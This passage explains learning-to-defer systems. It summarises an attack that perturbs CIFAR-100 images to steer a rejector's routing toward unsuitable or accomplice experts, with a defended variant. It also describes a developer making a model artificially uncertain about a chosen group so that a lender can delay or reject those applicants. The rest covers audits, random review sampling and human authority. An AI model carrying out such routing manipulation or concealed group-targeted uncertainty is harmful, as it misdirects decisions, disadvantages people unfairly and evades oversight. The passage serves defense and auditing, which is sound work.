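An attacker can also change who decides a case, without altering the model or the experts, by misleading the rejector. The attacker might want to send cases to an unsuitable decision-maker, overload an expert, or direct paid work to an accomplice. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) made small changes to CIFAR-100 images to mislead a rejector that chose among a classifier and three simulated experts, one of which knew only a few categories. They also trained a second rejector with a penalty on how much small image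 changes could alter its scores.

| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary rejector | Accuracy, defended rejector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Send cases to any unsuitable decision-maker | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Send cases to the first expert | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Send cases to the second expert | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Send cases to the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

The defense lowers accuracy by 5.8 percentage points when nobody attacks. If all errors count equally, it is worthwhile when attackers alter more than about 10% of the images to send them to the weak expert, or 15% in the more general attack. A hospital that controls the scanners may reasonably skip the defense, while a website that accepts uploads from strangers may need it. Monitoring each expert's share of the cases would reveal a large attack that directs cases to one expert, but could miss an attack that alters only a few carefully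 chosen images.

Rabanser shows that a system's own developer can make the model artificially uncertain about a chosen group while keeping its predictions accurate. A lender could then turn away applicants from that group, or make them wait for a review, and blame the model's uncertainty.

Such a model is underconfident. If it reports 60% confidence for a group but is right 95% of the time, an auditor can detect the gap with labeled cases, which must include people from that group. Rabanser combines this audit with a way to verify that the model's outputs are genuine, since a dishonest owner could otherwise show the auditor a different model.

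### A model that stops deferring

The best deferral rule gives each case to whoever is more likely to be right, so a model that improves should defer less. Suppose the expert is 90% accurate on every kind of case, and the model is equally accurate on every kind:

| Model's accuracy | Model's confidence | Who decides | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | expert | 90% |
| 95% | 95% | model | 95% |
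| 80% | 95% | model | 80% |

The system stops deferring in both of the last two rows. Compared with leaving every case to the expert, it gains five percentage points in one and loses ten in the other, so the hospital can't tell from the number of deferrals whether it has gained or lost.

As deferrals decline, the hospital also loses the evidence that could settle the question. While the expert is deciding cases, the hospital can compare those decisions with the model's predictions. Once the model decides every case, these comparisons stop and the record of the expert's accuracy goes out of date.

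*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a similar problem in decisions where the true outcome is visible only for accepted people. A bank, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Another model can predict the missing outcomes, but its errors then distort the measurements.

Sending a random share of cases for review provides real outcomes instead. Suppose the hospital handles 10,000 cases a month and picks 200 at random, regardless of the model's confidence. If later tests establish the true diagnoses, the hospital should find about 10 errors with the 95% accurate model and 40 with the 80% accurate model. That difference is too large to be due to chance. If the hospital kept using the 80% accurate model, the model would make 1,000 more errors a month than the expert would.

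The selection has to be random because the errors that matter here are ones the model makes with high confidence, and reviewing only its least confident answers would miss them. As with deferred cases, reviewers should decide before seeing the model's answer.

Without confirmed diagnoses, the hospital can still compare the model with the expert. With two possible labels and independent errors, the expert should disagree with the 95%-accurate model on about 28 of the 200 cases and with the 80%-accurate model on about 52. If the expert and the model tend to make the same mistakes, they will disagree less often and the model will look better than it is.

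A random sample may contain too few cases from a small group. If children account for 100 of the 10,000 cases, the 200 sampled will include only about two of them. The hospital could instead review half the children's cases and 2% of the rest. To estimate the overall error rate, it would count each reviewed child's case as two cases and every other reviewed case as 50.

Dang and colleagues also use random choices to keep gathering evidence, but their method picks among the possible labels as well as the experts. In a hospital with two labels and three experts, 40% of the random choices would be arbitrary diagnoses, so the hospital should randomize only which cases people review.

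Checking a model gets harder as it improves. In the earlier calculation, 300 answers without an error were enough to bound the error rate at 1%, but a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. A 90% accurate expert also becomes a poor check on a very accurate model. If the model is right 99.9% of the time, the expert will disagree with it about 101 times in 1,000, and the model will be wrong in about one of those disagreements. The hospital then needs confirmed diagnoses from a more reliable source.

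### Accuracy does not settle authority

Learning to defer minimizes wrong decisions, whether the model or a person makes them. It therefore gives each decision to whoever is more likely to be correct, even if someone else is entitled to make it. A patient has the right to refuse an operation even if a surgeon or a model is better at predicting which treatment the patient will be glad to have had. A model that deferred only to more accurate people would defer to the patient less as it improved.

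The objective also assumes that the labels in the training data are correct. In Mozannar and Sontag's hate speech experiment, those labels came from human annotators. If a moderator from the targeted community saw an insult that the annotators had missed, the loss would count the moderator as wrong, and the trained model would send that moderator fewer such tweets. More data wouldn't solve this, because the disagreement is about whose judgment should define the label.

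The right penalties can also differ between patients. One patient may accept a risky operation for a small chance of a cure, while another with the same scan may prefer to wait. Calibrated probabilities can inform both choices, but they can't determine how much each patient should value a longer life or time out of hospital.

The law sometimes requires a person to be involved regardless of accuracy. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Lenders and colleagues note that it gives little detail on how to provide it. A rejector that hands people only the cases the model is unsure about might leave the most consequential decisions to the model because it is confident about them.

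An institution that wants people to keep authority over certain decisions can list those decisions and apply the rejector only to the others. This may increase errors. If the model is 95% accurate and the person 90%, reserving 1,000 decisions for the person adds about 50 errors. The deferral objective gives no value to the person's authority, so the institution has to decide whether it is worth the additional errors.
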